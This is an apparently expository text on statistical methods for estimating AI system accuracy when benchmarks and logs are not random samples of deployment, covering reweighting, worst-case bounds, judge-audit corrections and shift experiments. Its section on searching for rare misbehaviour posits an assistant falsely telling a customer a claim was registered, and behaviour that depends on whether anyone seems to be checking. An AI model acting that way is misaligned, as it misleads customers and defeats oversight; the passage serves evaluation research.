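Without a sample from deployment, evaluators often average a model's results over a benchmark as if its questions were such a sample. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) examined this practice in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They used four benchmarks: ANLI, which tests whether a statement follows from a text; HellaSwag, in which models choose how a described event continues; CommonsenseQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions; and a set of news stories to summarise. They tested between eight and 14 models on each. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, so the scores themselves are now out of date.

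To test whether the questions were independent, Siska and colleagues shuffled each model's results among the questions, which preserves the model's average but breaks any link between questions. The real results fell into clearer groups than the shuffled ones, with models tending to succeed or fail on the same questions. On CommonsenseQA, the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the groups are and can't exceed 1, was 0.61 for the real results and 0.29 after shuffling. Shuffling also removes ordinary differences in difficulty, so part of the gap may only reflect that some questions were hard for every model. On ANLI, however, the researchers found a more specific cause. Questions tended to produce similar results when the dataset's makers had recorded similar explanations for models' errors, such as a failure to add up figures. Twenty questions that all depend on addition therefore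 provide less evidence about general ability than twenty unrelated ones.

Changing the weight of each question also changed the rankings. When Siska and colleagues based the weights on the groups, some models moved by up to five places. Across 100,000 random sets of weights, scores varied by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of these sets, but the order almost never changed on the news summaries.

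The experiment with random weights is less alarming than it looks because weights drawn in this way move an average about as much as a fresh random sample of the same number of questions would, and the 10% is the range over 100,000 attempts. The swaps on ANLI mainly show that the two models were too close to separate with 1,200 questions. The group-based weights are better evidence that rankings can depend on which questions a benchmark's makers happened to include. A later study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), reworded benchmark questions and concludes that benchmarks may still be a reasonable way to compare models but overestimate how well each one performs.

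Benchmark makers often don't report even the uncertainty they could calculate. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used statistical tests to compare models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) offers methods for calculating this uncertainty. The choice of method depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set of questions) or generalized accuracy (across the wider universe of similar questions).

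Suppose the insurer's benchmark has 1,000 questions and the assistant gets 868 right. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy is 86.8%, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain because the benchmark could have included other questions. The ordinary formula gives generalized accuracy a margin of 2.1 points, from 84.7% to 88.9%.

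Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared simple averages with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. When its assumptions held, the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to the simple averages, with narrower intervals. It can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, which an average conceals. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, their results varied more between questions but less between repeated answers to the same question. A user who asks one question once therefore has more reason to worry about inconsistency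 on the arguments.

Intervals for generalized accuracy assume that the questions represent a larger population (a superpopulation), but the makers of a benchmark write or choose its questions. The interval describes the uncertainty there would be if they had drawn the questions at random, and it doesn't include any bias in their choices. That is why the insurer's interval doesn't contain the assistant's accuracy in deployment, 95.8%.

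### Meng's identity and the value of a million logs

Meng's identity shows what it would take for a company's very large set of logs to make up for the lack of a random sample. In a population of N cases, let G equal 1 for each case the system gets right and 0 for each one it gets wrong. Let R equal 1 for each case in the sample and 0 for the rest. The fraction sampled, f, is the average of R over the population.

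The sample's success rate is the number of sampled successes divided by the number of sampled cases, which is mean(RG)/f. The true success rate is mean(G). The difference between them is therefore

[mean(RG) − f × mean(G)]/f

The expression in brackets is the covariance of R and G, a measure of how far selection and success go together. A covariance equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. For R, which is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of G and dividing by f gives

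error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the correlation between whether a case is sampled and whether the system succeeds on it, multiplied by a term for how much of the population is missing from the sample and a term for how much results vary between cases. This is algebra, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the sampled cases are scored correctly.

Suppose a company has logs of one million conversations out of 100 million. Its assistant has the same accuracy as the insurer's, 95.8%, which makes σ about 0.2. Successful conversations are slightly more likely to be in the logs, with a correlation of 0.005. Then f is 0.01, the middle term is √99, or about 9.95, and

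error = 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.2 ≈ 0.01

The accuracy measured from the logs is about 96.8%, which is one percentage point too high. A random sample of n conversations has a typical error of σ/√n, which equals 0.01 when n is 400. By this measure, the million logs estimate accuracy about as well as 400 random conversations would.

An analyst who treated the logs as a random sample would calculate a margin of error of only 0.04 points, but the estimate is off by about 25 times that much. Collecting more logs in the same way would narrow the interval around a wrong figure, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

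In this example, even a correlation as small as 0.005 means that the logs include about 1.01% of successful conversations and only 0.76% of unsuccessful ones, so failures are a quarter less likely to appear. That could easily happen if annoyed customers close the window before agreeing to share their conversation. The correlation could not exceed about 0.021 here, because at that point every logged conversation would be a success.

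Random sampling works by keeping the correlation tiny, typically about 1/√N. For 100 million conversations, that is 0.0001, one fiftieth of the correlation in the example. Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 in survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, where Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report their preference. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

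Size does help once a sample covers almost everyone. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that a 99% sample would give an accurate estimate even if selection were somewhat biased. With 99 million of the 100 million conversations and the same correlation, the error would be about 0.01 percentage points. Bias remains a problem in large samples that are not nearly complete.

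The company can't calculate the correlation from its logs, since R equals 1 for every conversation in them. Meng could calculate it for the election because the votes were eventually counted. Similarly, a company might estimate it by comparing its logs with a small random sample of all its conversations. It could then use that estimate to judge other logs collected in the same way. If it wants to know about next year's conversations, it also has to allow for changes that the identity doesn't describe, because none of this year's logs belong to that population.

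### What can be said about cases nobody has tested

Some conclusions are possible even if the sample contains no cases of a certain type. Suppose the insurer's test covers routine and unusual requests but no rare ones. It knows the shares of the three types and the success rates on the two it tested. Those two contribute

0.90 × 98% + 0.09 × 80% = 95.4%

to overall accuracy. Rare requests add nothing if the assistant gets all of them wrong and one percentage point if it gets all of them right. Overall accuracy therefore lies between 95.4% and 96.4%. Accuracy on rare requests could be anything from 0 to 100%.

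The width of the overall range equals the share of cases that the test left out. If the missing type made up 10% of requests, the range would be ten points wide. An insurer that only needs an average above 95% can accept the assistant without testing any rare requests, but one that wants at least 75% on every type has learned nothing about whether rare requests meet that standard. The missing cases can also matter more than their share suggests if mistakes on them are expensive. If each error on a rare request costs £5,000, 1,000 rare requests could cost anywhere between nothing and £5 million.

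The range doesn't depend on any assumption about rare requests, but it does depend on the tested routine requests being representative of the untested ones, and on the insurer knowing how common each type will be. Without the first assumption, little can be concluded. For example, the company with a million logs has seen 1% of its conversations. If it assumes nothing about the other 99%, it can conclude only that its overall accuracy is between about 1% and just under 100%.

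Similar bounds apply when a company relies on two safeguards without knowing whether they fail together. Suppose the insurer adds a checker that would miss a mistake on 10% of requests, while the assistant makes mistakes on 4.2%. If the two failed independently, both would fail on 0.42% of requests. *R-BED* gives the limits that hold without independence. The chance that both fail is at most the smaller of the two rates, and at least their sum minus one, or zero if that is negative. Here the chance is between 0, if the checker catches every mistake, and 4.2%, if it misses all of them because the same requests are hard for both.

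### What the impossibility results prove

The insurer may have many recent requests for which nobody has worked out the correct answer. Estimating accuracy from these would avoid slow and expensive expert checking, but it requires assumptions about how the new cases differ from the old, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*.

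Their result is about classification, in which a system assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. They assume the evaluator has complete knowledge of the inputs and correct labels in the test distribution and of the inputs in use, which is more than anyone has in practice. The evaluator can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in use if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation between inputs and correct labels in use.

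For example, suppose a spam filter marks an email as spam whenever it contains the word "prize". Half of the test emails are spam, and the word occurs in 60% of the spam and 10% of the other mail, so the filter classifies about 75% of the test emails correctly. The share of emails containing the word rises from 35% in the test to 50% in use.

One explanation is that spammers are sending more email but writing it the same way as before. Spam would then make up 80% of all email, and the filter's accuracy would be 66%. Another explanation is that the word has become more common but is as good evidence of spam as before, in which case accuracy would be 77%. The developer sees the word in half of the emails either way, so the developer can't tell which accuracy figure is right without correct labels for some of the new emails or outside knowledge about what changed.

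Statisticians call the change in the share of spam "label shift" and the change in the inputs, when their meaning stays constant, "covariate shift". A developer who knows which one has occurred can correct for it by reweighting the test results. Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating accuracy can be right for every kind of shift. They also propose a method based on the model's confidence in its answers, and report that its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods across a range of image and text datasets. Their theorem implies that the method relies on some regularity in the shifts they tested and, as they acknowledge, must fail on others.

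Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied the harder task of training a good classifier for new cases. In their setting, the learner has examples with correct labels from a source distribution, but only inputs without labels from the target distribution where it will be used. They considered three assumptions that researchers had hoped would make this possible:

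- The inputs from the two distributions look alike to the family of classifiers the learner can choose from.
- Some classifier in that family has a low error on both distributions.
- The relation between inputs and correct labels is the same in both, which is the covariate shift assumption.

Earlier work had shown that the first two assumptions together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that replacing either one with covariate shift removes the guarantee.

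In the simplest example, the cases are evenly spaced points along a line. The training data occupy the odd-numbered points, where the correct label is always 0, and the later cases occupy the even-numbered points, where it is always 1. Both sets cover the same stretch of line, so a classifier that divides the line at one point splits them in almost the same proportions. The correct label at each point never changes, so covariate shift holds. Yet a classifier that always answers 0 is right on all the training data and wrong on every later case.

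The proof of the general result compares two possible worlds. The learner sees the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled target inputs in both, but the correct labels of the target cases are all 1 in one world and all 0 in the other. Any classifier the learner produces has error rates in the two worlds that add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong on half or more of the target cases, which is no better than guessing at random between the two labels. For every learning method and any finite amount of data, there is therefore a way of labelling the target cases that gives the method at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

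In the example, the training data and later cases have no points in common, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that adding a very small share of training cases at the missing points would not change the outcome. The two would then overlap in principle, but a training sample of realistic size would probably contain none of the added cases. A follow-up paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, concludes that guarantees under covariate shift require either strong prior knowledge of the task or prohibitively large training samples.

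These theorems describe what the data can guarantee in the worst case. Real shifts may be much milder, so the theorems don't predict that a system will fail on new cases. They also assume that nobody has correct labels from the target distribution. If the insurer wants to know about last month's requests, it can get such labels by having experts check a few hundred chosen at random. It can't do this for next year's requests, so it has to assume something about how they will relate to the ones it already has, and the data alone can't show whether that assumption is true.

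## Statistical methods for correcting a non-random sample

An insurer that can't sample next year's requests can still correct its test results if it makes an assumption about how the tested cases differ from later ones. The simplest assumption is that only the mix of case types differs.

### Reweighting by case type

The insurer's benchmark has too few routine requests and too many of the other types. To correct for this, the insurer divides each type's share in deployment by its share in the test and uses the result as a weight. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the calculation is:

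| Type | Deployment share | Test share | Weight | Items | Correct | Correct × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 600 | 588 | 882 |
| Unusual | 9% | 30% | 0.3 | 300 | 240 | 72 |
| Rare | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 958, and the weights of all 1,000 items add up to 1,000. The corrected accuracy is therefore 95.8%, which matches the true accuracy in deployment, while the uncorrected accuracy is 86.8%.

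Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. Importance weighting is the more general method, in which each case x has its own weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

where q(x) is the probability of the case in deployment and p(x) is its probability in the test. This allows for features such as the length of a message, which don't divide neatly into a few types. But somebody then has to estimate the ratio for every case, and mistakes in the ratios become mistakes in the corrected score.

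Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. A common rule of thumb expresses this as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is

1,000² / (600 × 1.5² + 300 × 0.3² + 100 × 0.1²) = 1,000,000 / 1,378 ≈ 726

By this rule, the 1,000 weighted items are equivalent to about 726 random ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.2 to about 1.5 percentage points. The rule overstates the margin here because it assumes that results vary equally within every type. The assistant nearly always gets routine requests right, so the heavily weighted results vary least. Calculating the uncertainty separately for each type gives a margin of about 1.1 points.

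The loss is much worse when the test includes too few items of the most common type. If only 50 of the 1,000 items were routine, with 650 unusual and 300 rare, each routine item would have a weight of 18 and the effective sample size would be about 62.

### What reweighting requires

The correction works if the insurer knows the deployment shares, every type that occurs in deployment also occurs in the test (overlap), and accuracy within each type is the same in both. The benchmark example meets all three conditions because its figures were invented to meet them.

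Suppose the insurer doesn't know the shares and takes them from the volunteers' logs, which contain no rare requests. Reweighting the benchmark to that mix gives 97.6%, which reproduces the bias in the logs. If the insurer instead overestimates the shares of the harder types and assumes a mix of 80%, 15% and 5%, it gets 92.4%. The insurer couldn't detect either mistake from the benchmark results.

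If the insurer knows the shares but tests only on the volunteers' logs, there is no overlap for rare requests. The logs contain none, so the weight for rare requests would be 1% divided by zero. Statistical software may drop the missing type and rescale the others, which gives 96.4%. This assumes that the assistant does as well on rare requests as on the rest, and the estimate would be the same if it failed all of them. A single rare request among 1,000 logs would technically restore overlap, but it would have a weight of 10, and the estimate for rare requests would depend entirely on whether the assistant got that one right.

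The hardest problem to notice is a difference in accuracy between benchmark requests and customers' requests of the same type. The benchmark's routine questions may be neatly written, whereas customers type theirs on a phone and leave things out. If the assistant gets 94% of customers' routine requests right, instead of the 98% it gets right on the benchmark, its true accuracy is 92.2%, but the reweighted benchmark estimate is still 95.8%. The insurer could divide routine requests into tidy and untidy ones and weight each group separately, if the benchmark includes some untidy ones. Narrower types make it more plausible that accuracy is the same on benchmark and customer requests within each type, but they also leave fewer cases in each group and make it more likely that the benchmark has no cases of some types.

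### Reweighted scores for language models

Evaluators of language models have begun to use such weights, though often without data on deployment. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines four benchmarks into one score, with 40% of the weight on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 30% on the easier levels of a harder mathematics set, 20% on science questions and 10% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The paper calls these weights illustrative and repeats the calculation with others. The preferred combination of model and prompting strategy depends on the weights, so a buyer whose work involves little arithmetic could reasonably choose a different combination.

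*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmark makers publish deployment-weighted scores for a few standard settings, along with a measure of how much results vary between tasks. These scores would help buyers whose use resembles one of the settings. A company with an unusual mix of work would need the scores for each task to apply its own weights.

Weights can also apply to individual prompts. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) tries to predict a model's score on a new programming benchmark from its results on an existing one. It fits a neural network to the prompts of each benchmark, uses the two networks to estimate how probable each existing prompt would be in the new benchmark, and weights the existing results accordingly. The method assumes that for a fixed model and scoring rule, the distribution of prompts determines expected performance. This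 is true of the complete distribution, but the networks only approximate it, and two benchmarks with similar-looking prompts can differ in how strictly their tests check the code. Predicting a score on a second benchmark is also easier than predicting performance in deployment, because the second benchmark's prompts are available.

### When the deployment shares are unknown

An insurer that doesn't know the future mix may still be able to limit how far it will depart from the benchmark's. Suppose it is confident that no type will be more than 1.5 times as common in deployment as in the benchmark. The worst mix within that limit has as many hard requests as possible, which means 15% rare, 45% unusual and 40% routine. Accuracy on it would be

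0.15 × 40% + 0.45 × 80% + 0.40 × 98% = 81.2%

The assistant will therefore average at least 81.2% on any mix within the limit, as long as its accuracy on each type stays the same. This bound is far below the true figure of 95.8% because it is calculated without knowing the shares.

For a worst-case subgroup estimate, the evaluator chooses a share α and calculates average accuracy on the worst-served group that makes up at least that share of the cases. In the insurer's deployment, the worst-served 10% of requests consist of all the unusual and rare ones, and the assistant answers 76% of them correctly. It answers 40% of the worst-served 1% correctly, and 93.6% of the worst-served half.

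In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) also look for the smallest α at which the result is still acceptable, which they call a certificate of robustness. If the insurer requires 75% correct answers, this α is 8%, so any group that is defined by its mix of types and makes up at least 8% of requests gets at least 75% correct answers. The certificate does not cover the rare requests, which make up only 1%.

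Real evaluations need this method because nobody knows in advance which combination of features will cause trouble. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, developed a version for studies of treatments and policies. They used US survey data from 2009 to estimate how enrolling in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, affected visits to the doctor. Among Hispanic citizens, the estimated effect changed direction depending on whether they had a professional degree. An analyst who looked at ethnicity and education separately could have missed this.

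With many features, each combination may contain only a handful of cases. Evaluators therefore fit a second model that predicts success from the features, and average its lowest predictions. Errors in the second model can bias the result. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) proposed a correction for these errors. It also warned that the second model may smooth over small groups with very poor results, which makes the estimate too optimistic. Li and colleagues say that the correction doesn't remove the bias and that its proof contains important errors, and they offer a different estimator.

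Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method against a real change of setting. They trained a model to diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on emergency department records from one hospital, and evaluated it on 10,000 other patients from the same hospital. Doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients at that hospital and 23% at a second hospital. The researchers kept the patients' demographics and rate of sepsis fixed, let the pattern of test orders vary, and found the groups of different sizes on which the model performed worst. When the group was 39% of patients, its ordering rate was 23%, as at the second hospital. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to its estimated accuracy for this group and well within the 95% confidence interval.

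This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two hospitals in one health network with similar patients. The researchers also used the second hospital's ordering rate to decide which group to compare. An evaluator who knows nothing about the new setting would have to guess the size of the shift. Without a limit on the shift, the worst case can be absurd. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives the example of a hospital that tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

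Worst-case estimates are also limited by the data they use. Subbaswamy and colleagues say that emergency department records can't reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events there never happen in an emergency department. Jeong and Namkoong likewise assume that outcomes stay the same for people with the same measured characteristics. The insurer would again have to assume that accuracy is equal within a type.

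### How strong unmeasured selection would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong that assumption would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the insurer obtains volunteers' logs that include all three types of request, and the reweighted accuracy is again 95.8%. Even among customers who made the same type of request, those who got a wrong answer may have been less willing to share their conversations. The insurer can't measure this difference because it never sees the missing conversations.

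It can work out the consequences of any given amount of selection, though. Let k be the number of times more likely a successful request is to appear in the logs than a failed one of the same type. If the logs show an error rate of e within a type, the true error rate is

k × e / (k × e + 1 − e)

The insurer applies this to each type and combines the results using the deployment shares. With k = 1 there is no selection, and accuracy is 95.8%. Accuracy falls to 95% when k reaches about 1.24, which means failed requests are about a fifth less likely to appear. It falls to 90% only when k is about 3.

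A claim of at least 95% accuracy is therefore fragile. In the earlier example of a million logs, failures were a quarter less likely to appear, and a bias of that size would be more than enough to overturn the claim. A claim of at least 90% is much safer, because overturning it would require customers to be only about a third as likely to share wrong answers as right ones.

The calculation doesn't show which value of k is realistic. Analysts often judge this from the selection they can measure. If volunteering varies little with age, region and type of policy, they may think it unlikely to vary greatly with something they haven't recorded. This is only a plausible guess unless somebody checks whether measured and unmeasured differences tend to occur together.

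Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, tested it on two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. Many Labs 1, with 36 sites, and the Pipeline project, with 29 study populations, together provided 680 studies of 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, the researchers predicted the results at one from the results at the other, as if the first were unknown. They adjusted for measured characteristics of the participants such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They then counted how often their prediction intervals contained the real results.

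The 95% intervals contained the result less than 95% of the time, both when the researchers ignored differences between sites and when they reweighted to adjust for measured differences. People with the same recorded characteristics responded differently at different sites. Jin and colleagues also cite research on welfare-to-work programmes in which measured characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

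They then put the measured and unmeasured shifts on a common scale and found that the unmeasured shift was often smaller. An analyst could therefore use the measured shift as a rough limit on the unmeasured one. Intervals built this way had valid coverage. Intervals that allowed for the worst possible unmeasured shift also had valid coverage but were much wider. To set the size of that shift, the researchers also had to use results that an analyst wouldn't normally have.

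Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the sites differ in many small, accidental ways that do not tend to push results in one direction. They limit their conclusions to settings like these, where the laboratories were trying to run the same experiment, and exclude cases where one site deliberately recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. An insurer moving its assistant from one regional office to another might be in a similar position, although nobody has shown that the pattern holds for AI systems. The comparison does not extend to the insurer's benchmark, because its makers added hard cases on purpose. Fraudsters also choose their requests on purpose, which would push accuracy in one direction.

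### Correcting machine grading with a small random audit

All these corrections need cases with known results, and expert checking is expensive, so companies often use a second language model, called a judge, to grade replies. A judge can grade every conversation in the logs, but it makes mistakes, and averaging over more conversations doesn't remove them.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of expert checks to correct the judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific data such as protein structures and satellite images, where a trained system can predict measurements that are costly to make. It is closely related to an older method from survey sampling, the difference estimator. For an average, the formula is

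estimate = mean of f over all N cases − mean of (f − Y) over the n audited cases

where f is the judge's grade and Y is the expert's, each 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, measures how far the judge is too generous on average.

Suppose the judge grades 100,000 of last month's replies and passes 97.5% of them. Experts check a random 1,000 of these and find that the judge passed 20 they mark wrong and failed three they mark right. The judge's pass rate in this sample is therefore too high by 17 in 1,000, or 1.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 replies is 97.5% − 1.7% = 95.8%.

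The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. Here the margin is about 0.9 points. If the insurer used the experts' 1,000 grades and ignored the judge, it would be 1.2 points, and reducing that to 0.9 would take about 1,750 expert checks. The judge saves all this work even though it misses 20 of the 42 wrong replies in the audit.

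If a worse judge disagreed with the experts on 10% of replies, the margin would be almost 2 points, and the insurer would get a smaller margin by using only the experts' grades. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's grades by a number λ, which the method chooses from the data. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the experts' grades, and at λ = 1 it is the original formula. The paper reports that the tuned version is "essentially never worse" than either. When planning an audit, the insurer can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate how many expert checks it needs to detect a difference of a given size. An insurer that treats the judge's grades as if they were the experts' will order too few expert checks.

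The judge must also be independent of the audit for the results to be valid, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). If engineers adjust the judge's instructions until it agrees with the experts on those 1,000 replies, it will look more accurate there than it is on the other 99,000, and the correction will be too small. Most applications of the method to AI evaluation also assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people grade next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). The paper develops a version for ranking language models when earlier results do influence that choice.

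Prediction-powered inference removes the judge's bias but not bias in how the cases were selected. For their basic method, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the audited cases and the rest come from the same distribution, and they extend it only to certain forms of distribution shift. If all 100,000 replies were to requests from the original volunteers, a perfect audit would give the insurer an estimate of 97.6%, the accuracy on volunteers' requests.

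Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine the audit with reweighting. They estimate a model's accuracy separately for each case type, using expert grades for a random subset and cheap signals, such as judges' scores and the model's stated confidence, for every case. The signals help to the extent that they explain which replies *within* a type are right. If R² is the share of the variation they explain and π is the fraction of cases that experts grade, the gain in efficiency is

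1 / (1 − (1 − π) × R²)

For example, if experts grade a tenth of the cases and the signals explain half the variation, each expert grade is worth about 1.8 grades used without the signals. Zhang and colleagues report gains of 2.73 to 11.03 times across eight benchmarks and three models.

They also derive a version that weights the results to a deployment distribution. It assumes that the shares are known, the types overlap and accuracy within a type doesn't change. Their experiments cover only the estimates for each type, so the deployment-weighted score has mathematical but not yet experimental support.

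### Searching for rare misbehaviour

Even a large audit will rarely catch failures that happen once in many thousands of requests. Some alignment researchers now propose looking for these failures using methods borrowed from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. They would collect examples of models misbehaving in actual use, form hypotheses about which conditions cause it, and test these by changing one condition at a time in realistic settings. After finding conditions that produce misbehaviour, they would reweight the results to estimate how often it happens across the tasks that matter.

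Suppose the insurer finds that the assistant told a customer it had registered a claim when the claims database had returned an error. Testers suspect this happens when the database fails and the customer is in a hurry. They build 500 such cases, and the assistant makes the false statement in 50 of them, or 10%. If these conditions arise in one request in 2,000, customers will receive the false statement in about one request in 20,000. The insurer would have had to check about 60,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

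The estimate depends heavily on how common the conditions are. If they arise in one request in 200, the false statements are ten times as frequent, and the 500 test cases can't be used to tell which rate is right. The insurer could count database errors in its records, but customers who were in a hurry would be harder to count. For conditions such as "the model has seen no sign that anyone is checking its work", the researchers would first have to agree on how to recognise them in a log.

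Testers would also need evidence that the model misbehaves as often in the constructed cases as it does under the same conditions in use. This is harder to show if they have altered the model itself. The proposal allows them to train or steer a model so that a rare behaviour becomes common enough to study, but the rate in the altered model is weak evidence of the rate in the original without a further argument connecting them.

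Reweighting can't account for conditions nobody has thought to search. If the figures used in the reweighting are right, adding up the misbehaviour from the conditions testers have found gives a minimum for the total rate. A maximum would also require a limit on how often the model misbehaves under all other conditions, which a targeted search doesn't provide.

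## Controlled experiments: shifted inputs, perturbations and adversarial search

In a controlled experiment, testers choose the conditions and measure how performance changes, which doesn't require a random sample of future use. Reweighting, by contrast, reuses results from cases that testers already have.

The insurer could try its assistant on requests from another company's customers. The result would reflect every difference between the two companies, including ones nobody has listed, but it would cover only that one combination of differences. The insurer could instead reword its own requests, or make the claims database return errors. It would then know exactly what had changed, but the results would cover only the kinds of change it had thought of. It could also pay people to look for requests that make the assistant fail. The requests they find would depend on their skill, time and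 tools, and may look more like a fraudster's messages than an ordinary customer's.

### Testing on data from another source

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers had tested for years on the same images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking barely changed. If developers had merely fitted their classifiers to the old test images, the most recent classifiers should have lost the most. They didn't, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

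Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied larger changes of source in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets. In one, the test images are tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In another, they are photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. Models were less accurate on the new sources than on further cases from the training sources.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models' scores on familiar data with their scores on new data. After a suitable rescaling, the points often lay close to a straight line. A developer could use such a line to predict a new model's score on the new data without testing it there. If one older model scores 90% on familiar data and 80% on data from a new hospital, and another scores 94% and 86%, then a new model that scores 92% on the familiar data should get about 83% at the new hospital. Miller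 and colleagues also found that the relation was weak for some shifts, so a developer has to check that it holds for the shift in question.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question what the line shows. Suppose a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass around them. If most cows in the new photographs are also on grass, a classifier that uses this cue well will do better on both sets. It will fail on cows in a barn, but the benchmark contains too few of those to reveal the problem. Salaudeen and colleagues worked out mathematically when a shift exposes reliance on such a cue, and showed that the line disappears when it does. They found that many popular benchmarks still show the line, which suggests that these benchmarks omit the shifts they were supposed to test. A good score on them is therefore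 weak evidence that a model will work where a familiar cue becomes misleading.

### Random splits and new conditions in two mines

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, September 2026) measures how misleading a random split can be. The researchers trained neural networks to locate a person in an old silver mine using a smartphone's magnetic sensor. Ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field differently in each stretch of tunnel, so a phone records a recognisable pattern as someone carries it past. The networks chose among 95 classes, most of which combined a location with a walking direction. The researchers measured precision, which is how often a network is right when it names a particular class, averaged over the classes.

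They trained 112 configurations, which differed in their inputs, network size and other settings, and tested each in three ways:

| Source of the test data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random split of the same recordings | 0.992 |
| A phone that supplied no training data | 0.797 |
| A person and a phone that supplied no training data | 0.532 |

Platte and colleagues compared each configuration's precision across the tests and found that the random split overstated it by a median of 0.14 for the new phone and 0.41 for the new person.

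Part of the gap came from how the researchers prepared the data. They cut each recording into overlapping windows, and at one setting neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their measurements. A random split then put near-copies of most test windows into the training data. When they started a window every 100 measurements instead of every two, precision on the random split fell by a median of 0.256 across 14 matched pairs of configurations. Some of that fall may be due to having fewer training windows.

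The random split was also a poor guide to which configuration to choose. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The rank correlation between results on the random split and results under new conditions was 0.33 for the new phone and 0.30 for the new person. This weak agreement came from 16 configurations that used only the strength of the magnetic field and failed in every test. Without them, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so those with the higher scores tended to do worse with a new phone or person.

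One reason may be that some inputs helped the networks recognise a recording rather than a place. In a second mine, adding the phone's tilt to one set of inputs raised median precision by 0.010 on the random split, but lowered it by 0.202 with a new phone and by 0.174 with a new person. This looks like shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a cue that works only in data like its training data. Salaudeen and colleagues say many image benchmarks leave out shifts in which such a cue fails. Here too, old and new scores were not linearly related.

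The researchers returned to the silver mine after 34 months with the person whose recordings they had kept out of training and a phone that hadn't been on sale when they trained the networks. They could reach only 42 of the original classes. In 95% of 299 repeated trainings, the networks' precision on those classes was still at least about 0.39, 16.5 times what guessing would achieve. That may be good enough for some uses, but a rescue team would probably want higher precision.

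The size of the gap is specific to this task and these recordings. Only two people walked the silver mine, so the result for a new person depends on one individual. But an insurer could make the same mistake by splitting messages at random when many come from the same customer. If it kept all of a customer's messages on one side of the split, it would at least be testing the assistant on new customers.

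### Changing the inputs and the surroundings

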